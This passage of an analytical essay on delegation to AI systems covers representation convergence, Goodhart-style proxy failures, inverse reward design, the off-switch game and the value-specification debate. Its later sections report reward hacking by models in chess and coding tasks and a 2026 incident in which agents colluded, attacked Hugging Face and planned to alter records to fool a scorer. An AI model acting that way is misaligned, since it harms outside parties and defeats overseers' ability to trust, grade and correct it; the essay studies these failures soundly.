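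Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can also remove too much. For one family of language models, it changed a correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from properties of each model separately. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend with language-model size did not reverse, so they consider convergence on overall distances an open question. They also re-examined the finding in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) that models agree on the shortest network of links joining all the items. About 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours, so the finding is weaker evidence of large-scale agreement than it appeared.

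The size of the collection matters even more for delegation. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, a collection so small that two models may choose the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores for pairs trained on the same kind of data stayed stable. The gains from stronger language models also levelled off among recent models.

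Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the finer scale of the comparison, since the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues describe the measure the same way, and found that agreement held steady when the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection. The models shared broad categories but organised the items within them differently. For a picture of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same make. A delegate that shared only broad categories with its client could tell a staircase from a ladder, but most of her unstated preferences are about how one staircase differs from another.

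*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tested models that learn to predict what happens in an environment. For several pairs of models, a simple mapping between their representations preserved planning performance, although differences in architecture limited how closely the representations converged.

### Do models agree with people?

Two models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. If the models share nine of an item's ten nearest neighbours, and a person's list shares eight with the first model's, that list must share at least seven with the second's. If the models share only one or two, the person's list could share eight with the first model's and none with the second's. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explicitly states the missing premise that human brains must also share the representation on which the models converge.

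Models may also converge because people made their training data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people. This possibility weakens the case that human concepts are natural, but it is encouraging for a client, who needs a delegate that shares her concepts whether or not they are the only natural ones.

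Direct comparisons with people give mixed results on whether agreement rises with scale. It seems to rise for colours. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, and the earlier researchers noted that larger models matched people better.

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compared language models with human judgements about which terms are most alike. Even small models had internal representations that closely matched people's judgements, and size did not appear to be the main reason for differences between models. But when researchers asked the models for their judgements, larger models agreed with people more, and only the largest models' answers matched people's as well as the internal representations did. A small delegate may thus have roughly the right concept without using it reliably, and greater capability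 may help mainly with using it.

Vision models have matched human similarity judgements less well. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), people and models rated how similar pictures of rocks were. Models trained on both images and language agreed best with people about categories of rock, ahead of models trained only to classify images. All the models agreed only modestly with people about individual pairs, but most pairs had just one or two human ratings, so some of that disagreement is probably noise. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that better performance did not make six vision models easier for people to interpret. The models that were easier to interpret agreed more with broad human judgements of similarity. With so few models, this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that more capable models automatically learn human-like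 concepts.

Results on finer distinctions are also mixed. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), people had chosen between pictures illustrating the same text. For every pair of vision and language models tested, the vision model's representations of the preferred pictures matched the language model's representations of the text better, on average, than those of the rejected pictures did. The models therefore captured some of what made people prefer one picture to another.

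*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' ratings were fairly close to people's when compared directly. The pattern of similarities among the sentences matched much less well, and people matched one another better than the models matched them. A client who checks a delegate's answers one at a time could therefore overestimate how closely the delegate's way of organising things matches her own.

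*Aligned Machine* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text or images into numbers for comparison. Text models agreed with human comparative judgements 57% to 69% of the time, and models that also handle images agreed 52% to 57% of the time. Guessing would score 50% if each comparison had two options.

Most of these studies measure agreement with an average person or a group of raters, whereas a delegate needs the concepts of one principal. When one language model delegates to another, both have learned from text, so their concepts are probably closer than those of a vision model and a language model. But the two language models may also share misconceptions about what this client calls usable, just as copies of one model share gaps in knowledge.

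## What an unfilled gap costs, and delegates that allow for it

A stair-builder that cannot find out about the walking frame will still build a staircase, and by premise 4 that staircase will fail the principal. How badly it fails depends on what the delegate does with the things nobody mentioned. It might leave them alone, settle them at random, or sacrifice them for the things it was told about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when a delegate will sacrifice them.

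### Four attributes and one budget

In the model, the world has L attributes, and the principal wants more of each. Her proxy includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Every attribute uses limited resources and has a floor below which it cannot fall. The delegate knows nothing about her real preferences and keeps raising the proxy in any way the resources allow.

By Theorem 1, if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. The proof is that if one were still above its floor, the delegate could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on a mentioned one, so the process would not have settled.

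Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. If each attribute starts at 5, which uses the whole limit, the true value is 20, and a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality starts at 10. If no attribute can fall below zero, the delegate ends with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement quality and no diversity or well-being. This raises the proxy from 10 to about 14.1 and lowers the true value from 20 to the same figure.

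The loss was certain from that starting point, because this budget allows a value of at most 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start instead from a ranking with plenty of diversity and well-being. With 7 units each of those two and 1 unit each of revenue and quality, the value starts at 16. If the delegate steadily shifts resources toward revenue and quality, the value rises to 20 as all four attributes reach 5, then falls to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, so the delegate cannot tell from it when to stop.

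Under Theorem 2, the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. A big enough change in any direction must be either infeasible or bad for the principal, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very low. Then, for any level of value, the delegate will eventually push the principal below that level if the attribute can fall far enough.

Neth's case of happiness and beauty shows how this happens. When beauty could not go below zero, the optimiser ended with a total of 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the optimiser takes it there, which raises happiness by only 0.07 and drops the total to about −5.7. The recommendation example never gets this bad, because the square of a negative amount is positive, so negative amounts would use up resources too. That example illustrates the first theorem better than the second.

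### When the loss does not follow

If all four attributes start at 3, the value is 12, and maximising the same proxy raises it to 14.1. The delegate has neglected half of what matters, but the principal is better off than before.

Neth also points out that the first condition of Theorem 2 fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can still do harm in such a world. Sometimes the same choice is best under both the proxy and the full objective. Suppose two attributes share a total of 5, a unit of the second is worth twice as much as a unit of the first, and the proxy includes only the second. Putting all 5 into the second is then best under both.

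Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today, and every attainable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. A delegate that fully optimises the proxy will then leave the principal worse off than when she started. A house that people already live in meets this condition, since the front door opens now and no staircase would make up for a door that never opens. A half-built house with no stairs may not meet it, because even a poor staircase may be an improvement. Delegated software work includes both kinds of case. A subagent that drafts a report usually has little to spoil, whereas one that is allowed to delete files has a great deal.

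The theorems also describe only the long run and give no rate of decline. And they assume that every attribute competes for resources, which handrail colour hardly does. One colour costs about as much as another, so a delegate that minimises cost will fit whichever is in the van and has no reason to pick the one the client likes least.

Premise 4 therefore holds quite widely if "fails" means that the principal gets less than she could have. She ends up worse off than before only if she has something to lose and the delegate gains by taking it.

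### Stronger optimisers with flawed rewards

Two experiments from 2022 tested whether better optimisers do more damage. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave agents flawed rewards in four simulated environments. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one than weaker agents did, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against a learned reward model, and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. The score from the larger reward model rose at first and then fell, much as in the recommendation example. But the larger of their two language models did not over-optimise noticeably more than the smaller one, so a more capable delegate does not always optimise harder.

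Later theory explains part of the variation. Maier and colleagues summarise results from 2024 and 2025 in which the outcome depends on whether extreme values of the proxy come mostly from real quality or mostly from error. A client might collect a thousand quotes for a staircase and take the cheapest. If the quotes differ because the builders' costs differ, she gets a bargain. If a few quotes contain a misplaced decimal point, the cheapest is almost certainly a misprint, and collecting more quotes doesn't help. If builders who misplace decimal points also measure badly, collecting more quotes makes her worse off. Maier and colleagues add that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because measuring the error would require the full objective.

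Recent language models also exploit flawed objectives. In a 2025 experiment that Maier and colleagues describe, researchers told reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they could not win legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win. Neth cites work from the same year in which models exploited flawed rewards in coding tasks and concealed it. These cases support premise 4, but they may have little to do with missing information, since the chess models had surely read enough about chess to know that people mean a legal win.

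### Treating the instruction as evidence

The theorems assume a delegate that maximises the stated objective. A delegate might instead treat the instruction as evidence about the full objective, as *Inverse Reward Design* proposes. The paper's central assumption is that designers write reward functions that work well in the situations they have in mind. The delegate can therefore infer a lot from the stated reward about what the designers want in those situations, but very little about others.

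In the main experiment, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training maps contain dirt and grass but no lava, so she never thinks about lava. The robot would have behaved the same way on those maps whatever value she had put on lava, so it should conclude nothing from the lack of a penalty.

Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava saves 3 points, and the robot considers −20, 0 and 20 equally likely values for the square. A robot that takes the reward literally uses 0 and drives across. A robot that averages the three values also gets 0 and drives across, so its uncertainty doesn't change what it does. The robot in the experiment instead planned for the worst value, under which the shortcut scores −17, so it would go round.

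With this method, the robot reliably avoided lava in the simple versions of the task. It did less well when Alice based her reward on the output of a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and targets. The robot then had to find a reward, defined on its raw observations, that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, which is considerably harder than when Alice's reward also uses the raw observations.

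*Inverse Reward Design* notes that the robot reasons like a pragmatic listener, with the reward function in place of the utterance. Like that listener, the robot depends on its assumptions about the speaker. It has to know which situations Alice had in mind, and its candidates have to include the right answer. If its only candidate values for lava were 0 and 20, the worst case would be 0, and it would take the shortcut.

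A robot that prepares for the worst also needs a reference point, an outcome it counts as neutral. In preliminary tests, the choice of reference point made a substantial difference, and typical behaviour on the training maps worked best. This resembles Shah's suggestion that a delegate should stick to "normal" strategies. According to the paper, the right choice will probably vary with the situation.

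The same caution would make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one in training. A stair-builder that worked like this would rarely do anything terrible, but would also refuse to install any design its client had not already approved in some form.

### Knowing only that proxies fail

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong asks what a delegate could do if it knew only that Goodhart's law applies. The full objective is U = V + W, where V is the proxy and W is the proxy's error. If every possible W is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel on average, and the delegate does best by maximising the proxy.

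But people who worry about Goodhart's law usually believe, more specifically, that maximising the proxy would be worse than carrying on as usual. That belief breaks the symmetry between positive and negative errors. In Armstrong's example, a nail factory has a proxy that counts straight pieces of metal. Suppose ordinary production scores 10 on the proxy with no error, while maximum production scores 100 with an error that is equally likely to be −120, −40, 40 or 120. On average the maximum is worth 100, so the delegate chooses it. If the delegate also knows that the maximum is worse than ordinary production, the error must be below −90. Only −120 is left, so the maximum is worth −20 and the delegate no longer chooses it.

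Greater capability makes the inference stronger. If a more powerful delegate could raise the proxy to 1,000, the error would have to be below −990. Armstrong counts this in the approach's favour, but acknowledges that the restriction is not enough to find a good objective.

One commenter objected that allowing for Goodhart's law may hardly change what the delegate does. If another policy scores 99 on the proxy by a quite different route, the delegate has learned nothing about that policy's error, which still averages zero, so it switches from the policy that scores 100 to the one that scores 99. To back off further, it would have to assume that policies with similar scores have similar errors, an assumption about the principal that it cannot get from Goodhart's law.

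Another commenter showed that a delegate could know much more and still not know when to stop. Suppose the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is x, and x and y can total at most 20. At the start, x = 2 and y = 10, so the value is 22. Raising x to 10 increases the value to 30, but raising it to 20 forces y to zero and reduces the value to 20. If x and y had already totaled 20 at the start, the delegate should not have raised x at all. The right stopping point depends on how much of the 20 is unused and how much the missing attribute is worth, and the proxy includes neither number.

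### A principal who teaches

In the cases so far, the principal writes one instruction and does nothing more. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the original assistance game, in which she stays involved. She and the robot share a reward, so she benefits when it learns what she wants. This gives her a reason to act differently from someone who is merely being watched.

Suppose a client is having two staircases built. She chooses the material for the first, and the builder chooses the material for the second after the oak has run out. She values oak at 10, pine at 9 and steel at 0. The builder knows she likes oak best but thinks pine and steel are equally likely to be her second choice, with the other worthless to her.

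If she chooses oak for the first staircase, she gets 10, and the builder then has to guess between pine and steel. That guess is worth 4.5 on average, so her expected total is 14.5. If she chooses pine, she gets 9, the builder learns that she likes pine, and she gets another 9, for a total of 18. She gives up 1 unit at the start to teach the builder and gains 4.5 on average later.

The builder has to recognise the choice as a lesson. A builder that did not already know that she liked oak, and assumed she was choosing only for herself, would conclude that pine was her favourite and keep using it after oak was available again.

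*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games and applies it to larger ones. In the solutions, the human teaches, the robot interprets her actions as teaching, and she does better as a result. But a computer worked out these solutions for both players together. A real client and builder have to arrive at the same convention by themselves, so they still need the shared assumptions of premise 3. The client also has to know what the builder is missing, since she has no reason to teach her wish if she doesn't realise it is unusual.

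### Proposing before acting

A delegate can also show the principal what it intends to do. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give a robot three options. It can act at once, which yields the action's value to the human. It can switch itself off, which yields zero. Or it can propose the action and wait, which yields the action's value if the human approves and zero if she switches the robot off.

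If the human approves exactly those actions that are good for her, proposing is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Unlike the averaging robot near the lava, this robot acts differently when it is uncertain, because it can now learn more.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

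The next table adds a more confident Rob, also from Neth, and one who is sure that Alice will not dislike the hotel. Rob might mistake a yes for a no, or a no for a yes. The last column gives the chance of such a mistake above which he does better by not asking.

| What Rob thinks the booking is worth | Book at once | Ask first | Error rate above which asking does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
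| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

Any value Alice loses by being asked a question has the same effect as an error. In the first row, Rob should ask as long as she would lose less than 8 units of value, and in the second only if she would lose less than 0.5.

The third row is the most worrying for an unusual principal. Suppose Alice would hate the hotel. Rob's prior rules this out, so he has nothing to gain by asking, and even a tiny risk of misunderstanding makes asking look like a mistake. If he did ask and Alice refused, he would have to treat her refusal as an error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain of the human's preferences defers to her only if she never makes mistakes. They think it is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off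 switch. But a delegate that is wrongly certain of its principal's preferences would make the same calculation.

Too much uncertainty is also a problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the tradeoff the original paper found. A robot too sure of itself has less reason to defer to a fallible human, and one too unsure defers so readily that it is not much use to her.

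Neth also objects that an agent may not want information even when it is free. The theorem behind the off-switch result assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can rationally turn down information, because it might mislead them. The lava-avoiding robot, which plans for the worst candidate, at least closely resembles such agents, so a designer cannot assume that a cautious agent will also defer. No real machine can be certain of updating correctly either, because exact updating takes too much computation. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that real delegates will accept free information, but this doesn't show that they would refuse it often.

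*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, 2025) considers a human and an AI that each know things the other does not. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information never lowers their expected payoff, but it can make the AI defer less often.

### Revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting the principal replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the delegate off. This alone guarantees nothing, because before the first interval ends, the delegate might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. Against the worst possible delegate, the principal's safest move is to switch it off immediately.

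They therefore add three conditions. The delegate must waste nothing, so it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for a mentioned one. It must change the world slowly relative to how often the principal revises the proxy. And each new proxy must mention the attributes where additional resources would currently add the most value for the principal. Each round then leaves her better off, until the lowest-ranked attribute in the proxy and the highest-ranked one outside it are equally worth improving.

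In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement quality started at 1, while diversity and well-being started at 7. One more unit of the budget of squares is worth about 0.5 if it goes to revenue or quality and about 0.07 if it goes to diversity or well-being, so a proxy that mentions only revenue and quality works well at first. The principal should stop the delegate when all four attributes reach 5, because another unit is then worth the same for each of them. This leaves her with a total of 20. If she doesn't stop the delegate, the same proxy brings her total down to 14.1.

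Another remedy is for the delegate to hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. If the principal also keeps revising the proxy so that it always includes the most and least worthwhile attributes, the process reaches the best attainable state.

Neth objects that a principal who could measure every attribute and knew what each was worth at every moment would hardly need a proxy. Holding other things constant has a similar problem, because the delegate has to know what those things are. A builder told to add stairs and change nothing else in the house must still decide whether dust, noise and lost floor space count as changes.

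Neth considers a less demanding version, in which the principal stops the delegate whenever things get worse and then looks for a better proxy. The principal needs to know only whether her situation is improving, but even that can be hard to tell. The harm may have several possible causes, or it may come late, as when a client learns that her stairs are unsafe only after somebody falls.

### Asking and inferring

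Inverse reward design and Armstrong's proposal both work with the evidence the delegate already has, so the information ceiling still applies. They improve the decision the delegate makes despite what it doesn't know, as when a robot drives around lava without having learned that lava is bad.

A delegate that asks a question or proposes a plan gets new evidence. The argument against the intelligent delegate still stands, but it doesn't apply here, because the principal supplies what was missing. A principal who teaches by example also supplies new evidence, but the delegate has to infer what she means by it, and so faces all the difficulties of learning from behaviour.

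Proposals protect the principal better than they inform the delegate. The client with six unstated preferences, each of which matches the default 95% of the time, leaves the delegate missing about 1.7 bits of information. If it proposes the default staircase and she says only yes or no, her answer supplies about 0.83 bits on average. A yes, which has a 74% chance, settles everything. After a no, the delegate is missing about 3.3 bits, more than before it asked, because it knows that something is wrong but not which of the six preferences differ from the default. The proposal has kept it from building the wrong staircase, but it still doesn't know which one to build. It learns much more if she gives a reason, such as "no, I don't want carpet."

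Asking works only if the delegate sees that something is missing. The robot can notice lava because it looks unlike anything on its training maps, but nothing in an ordinary floor plan shows that one of the future users has a walking frame. If the delegate proposes a plan instead, it doesn't need to know what it has overlooked, because the client can compare the plan with her own wishes. But then she has to spot the problem. She will probably notice on a drawing that the stairs block the front door, but she may well miss that the steps are too steep for her mother.

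The principal also has to be able to answer the subagent's questions. When one software agent delegates to another, those questions usually go to the orchestrator, which may not know what the user wants. It can pass the question on or guess. If it guesses, the subagent receives only the orchestrator's prior, which looks like evidence about the user. When both agents run on the same model and the orchestrator has no further context, that guess adds almost nothing to what the subagent would have assumed.

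## Understanding what was meant and acting on it

Suppose the stair-builder does ask, the client answers that the front door must open fully, and the builder still puts the stairs across the door. A lack of information can't be the reason, because the client told the builder what she needed. But the staircase looks the same as one from a builder that never saw the plan, so a principal who sees only the result can't tell whether the delegate didn't know what she wanted or knew and did something else.

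The client could mention the door and order another staircase. If the new stairs also block the door, more information won't help. If they leave it clear, that doesn't prove the first builder was ignorant, because mentioning the door also makes it part of the stated objective. A builder that follows orders to the letter may have known about the door all along and ignored it because it wasn't in the order. A better test is to ask the builder, before it starts, what the client would think of stairs across the door. If it predicts that she would hate them and builds them anyway, it knew what she wanted when it built them.

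### The genie that knows

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until the outcome its user specified occurs. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so the user gives it her photograph and asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition rules out one bad outcome but leaves countless others, because the request still omits other things the user wants, such as for her to be healthy, unfrightened and in touch with her family. Yudkowsky concludes that a genie can safely grant a wish only if it shares all the standards the wisher would use to judge the result.

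The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so the story illustrates premises 1 and 4 for a delegate with no prior. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, responded in 2013 to the objection that an intelligent machine would know what the user meant. His answer was "the genie knows, but doesn't care". *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes the central passage. The programmers write the machine's goal at the start, when they understand human values imperfectly. The machine may later understand those values fully, but the original goal still determines how it uses that understanding.

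Bensinger argues that if the programmers add an instruction to adopt a better goal once the machine is clever enough to find one, they have to write that instruction in code too, before the machine can understand what they mean by it. If they describe the better goal slightly wrongly, the machine will follow that description and adopt the wrong goal.

People show that an agent can know a purpose without adopting it. A MIRI research agenda from 2017, which Barnett also quotes, points out that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only to promote reproduction. People who learn this do not decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

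Barnett stresses that Bensinger's genie obeys its makers. It pursues the goal they wrote but doesn't care what they meant by it. As premise 1 says, this failure begins with an omission, but the omission is in the goal rather than in what the delegate knows. Stating the goal completely would fix this failure, but it wouldn't fix a delegate that has a good instruction and pursues something else.

### What GPT-4 changed

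Barnett argues that language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguishes understanding human values from solving what MIRI called value identification, which requires an explicit function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. An AI could understand human values perfectly and still lie or stay silent when asked about them. GPT-4 does answer such questions, and Barnett thought its answers were approaching those of an average person. He expected that developers would soon be able to use such a model's answers as the function that nobody had known how to write.

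He had evidence that MIRI once considered this hard. Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the next year, he described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and his first explanation for the flood was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about.

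Much of the argument that followed was about what the earlier warnings had claimed.

| | What the warnings claimed | What they did not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | That it would be hard to specify human values, and also hard to make an AI care about them | That an AI would fail to understand human values |
| Yudkowsky, in a note added to his essay in 2024 | That human values are complex, which affects how much it takes to make a superintelligence want the right things | That a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict human values |
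| Soares, as Barnett quotes him | That an AI could learn about human values by reading and watching people, and the hard part is making it care | As far as he recalls, that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI |

Yudkowsky adds that the example in his essay is not about an AI. Barnett says he never claimed that GPT-4 cares about human values.

All three agree that nobody predicted a superintelligence unable to understand people. They disagree about the step between understanding and caring, and Barnett's quotations support him on that point. He suspects that MIRI expected machines to master language only shortly before they matched people at everything else, too late for that skill to help make them safe. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has since acknowledged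 that he and Yudkowsky did not expect GPT-4's level of language ability so early, and that this changes some of their models of AI.

For delegation, Barnett's point is a strong reply to premise 3. The designer that Marklund and colleagues describe may need millions of bits to specify safe outcomes from scratch, but a designer who already has a language model with decent judgement can write a few lines telling another system to consult that model. However, a short message that correctly identifies what people want does not make the delegate act on those wants.

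Barnett also anticipates the objection that judgement as good as an average person's is not good enough. He considers a higher standard unreasonable and inconsistent with Yudkowsky's essay, which was about judgements that any of its readers would make. That reading of the essay seems right. But a judge can agree with people about every ordinary staircase and still approve one with steps only 3 centimetres deep if a powerful optimiser searches for whatever the judge scores highest. GPT-4's sensible answers to ordinary moral questions are good evidence that a model can review an ordinary delegate's plans, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a far more capable system searched for the plans that the model rated highest.

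A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated the point. Around 2015, he wrote, many people on LessWrong expected an AI to rigidly pursue whatever goal it was given, to the extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. Anyone who uses these models can confirm that they usually do, but not always. The exceptions matter here because some occur even when the model understands what the user means.

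### A child, a tablet and a clear instruction

A parent tells a child that it is time to put the tablet down. The child sets it on the table and keeps watching.

The child understood the instruction. It shares the parent's language and household, and it has heard this instruction before. It inferred what a pragmatic listener would, then acted as a literal listener might. It needs to know what the parent meant, because a child who was guessing would sometimes stop watching by accident. A tenant who agrees to do some weeding, pulls up three weeds and goes indoors is exploiting the landlord's words in the same way.

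A longer instruction doesn't help much. If the parent says "put it down and stop watching", the child can turn away from the screen and keep listening. "You know what I mean" may work better because it removes the child's excuse, even though it adds nothing about what the parent wants. This only works if the child cares whether the excuse is believable. The same words would have no effect on a system that maximises a fixed score, unless they changed the score.

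A cleverer child will find better loopholes. The ability that lets a delegate notice an unmentioned front door also lets it notice an unmentioned way to avoid the work, and how it uses that ability depends on its goal. The child's goal is to watch a cartoon, but it is less obvious what a language model gains from a loophole.

### Agents that knew what was intended

A June 2025 report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined reward hacking, the practice of earning a high score in a way the user doesn't want. When METR asked models whether their conduct had matched the user's intentions, the models could answer that it had not. This rules out the simplest explanation, that they couldn't tell what the user wanted. But a question asked afterwards may prompt a judgement that the model never made while it was working.

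Reasoning recorded at the time is better evidence, and an incident in July 2026 produced a lot of it. OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had been trying to do, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

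OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that unintended faults in the test had made impossible. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

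The agents had already found a way to produce the answers the test asked for. They held back because a paper describing the test had led them to believe the scorer would also check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI had not included that check, but an agent that worries about failing such a check must know that its solution is not the intended one.

More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the most common reason agents gave was to learn about the scorer so they could trick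 it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access and resources that the group could share. Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

These agents already knew enough about what OpenAI wanted. They lacked information about the scorer, and they put a huge effort into gathering evidence, which is one of the things "more capable" can mean, about how OpenAI would grade them. The incident therefore doesn't support the argument that a delegate fails because its principal left something out. It is at least as much of a problem for the other side, because the agents already recognised that what they were doing was wrong, and understanding the principal better would probably not have stopped them.

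OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigation covered only those that had made contact with one another, so we can't infer from the 90% figure how a typical agent would behave. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The reasons an agent writes down may also differ from what caused its behaviour.

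A desire for a high score doesn't explain everything either. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. A few had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Still, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to volunteer.

### Learning to please the inspector

The investigation did not cover how this behaviour arose in training, but there is a general reason why training might produce something like it. In reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, assigns the score, and what the developer wants affects the training only through that score.

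Suppose the client trains a stair-builder on 1,000 practice jobs graded by an inspector. On 950 of them, the inspector passes exactly the staircases the client would. The other 50 are in halls too small for any safe staircase. The client would want the builder to say so, but the inspector gives no points for a missing staircase and overlooks dangerously narrow steps. A builder that does what the client wants can therefore score at most 950, while one that does whatever the inspector will pass can score 1,000. Training favors neither builder on the 950 jobs and favors the second on the other 50.

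That builder will also learn a lot about the client, because her wishes predict the inspector's verdict 95% of the time. It can correctly say what she would think of the narrow steps and still build them. A test of how well it understands her would not distinguish it from a builder that aims to please her.

A better inspector would narrow the gap. If only 5 of the 1,000 jobs had this fault, a builder would gain less by exploiting it, and a weak builder might never find it, though a more capable one would be more likely to. Even a grader that is right about every outcome it can judge may be open to interference. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump has a Regret Button, and the device steers away from any future in which the user presses it. In the story, a burning beam crushes the user before he can reach the button, and the device counts this as a success.

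Training doesn't always produce a builder that serves the inspector. The two aims lead to the same conduct on nearly every job, and a model first trained on human text may learn to be helpful more easily than it learns one grader's blind spots. Developers can also remove impossible tasks or give credit for reporting them. Barnett observes that models usually do what their users mean, which suggests that training often produces something close to the right aim.

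One detail of the July incident does hint that the agents had learned about graders in particular. Many were interested in altering the record of their actions so that the scorer would not see how they had reached their answers, but they discussed these plans openly in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues are unsure why. They say the agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it, or may have picked up the idea from the paper about the test.

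Listing the success criteria and allowing questions are the usual remedies for missing information, but both can fail when a subagent works for the grader's approval. The list helps a subagent that wants to satisfy the principal, but it also shows one that wants the grader's approval what it can safely neglect. Permission to ask questions has a similar limit, because the second subagent has no reason to ask about needs the grader won't check. For example, a builder working for the inspector's approval has no reason to ask the future owner who will use the stairs, unless the inspector will check that they suit someone with a walking frame.

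## What each side predicts as models scale, and what tests show

In 2026, several research groups tested whether stronger models are better at inferring unstated requirements. They gave agents tasks that left out an important requirement and checked whether the finished work met it anyway. These tests address the question more directly than the attack on Hugging Face, which provides little evidence because the agents knew well enough what OpenAI wanted.

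In the table below, the missing-information side accepts the four premises, and the inference side replies that language, context and common concepts usually supply what the principal left out.

| Prediction | Who makes it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models leave fewer discoverable gaps open | Both sides | Stronger models overlook as much as weaker ones |
| On missing gaps, errors fall to a floor and stay there | Missing-information side | Errors keep falling without new evidence, even for unusual principals |
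| Few gaps are truly missing | Inference side | Ordinary tasks often depend on facts that neither the evidence nor a good prior supplies |
| Capable agents look for evidence or ask before they act | Inference side | Stronger models guess as often as weaker ones where a question would have helped |
| Stronger models make confident mistakes about unusual principals | Missing-information side | Stronger models become less sure with such principals, or ask them more |
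| Each mistake does more harm | Missing-information side | Stronger agents' mistakes cost no more than weaker agents' mistakes |

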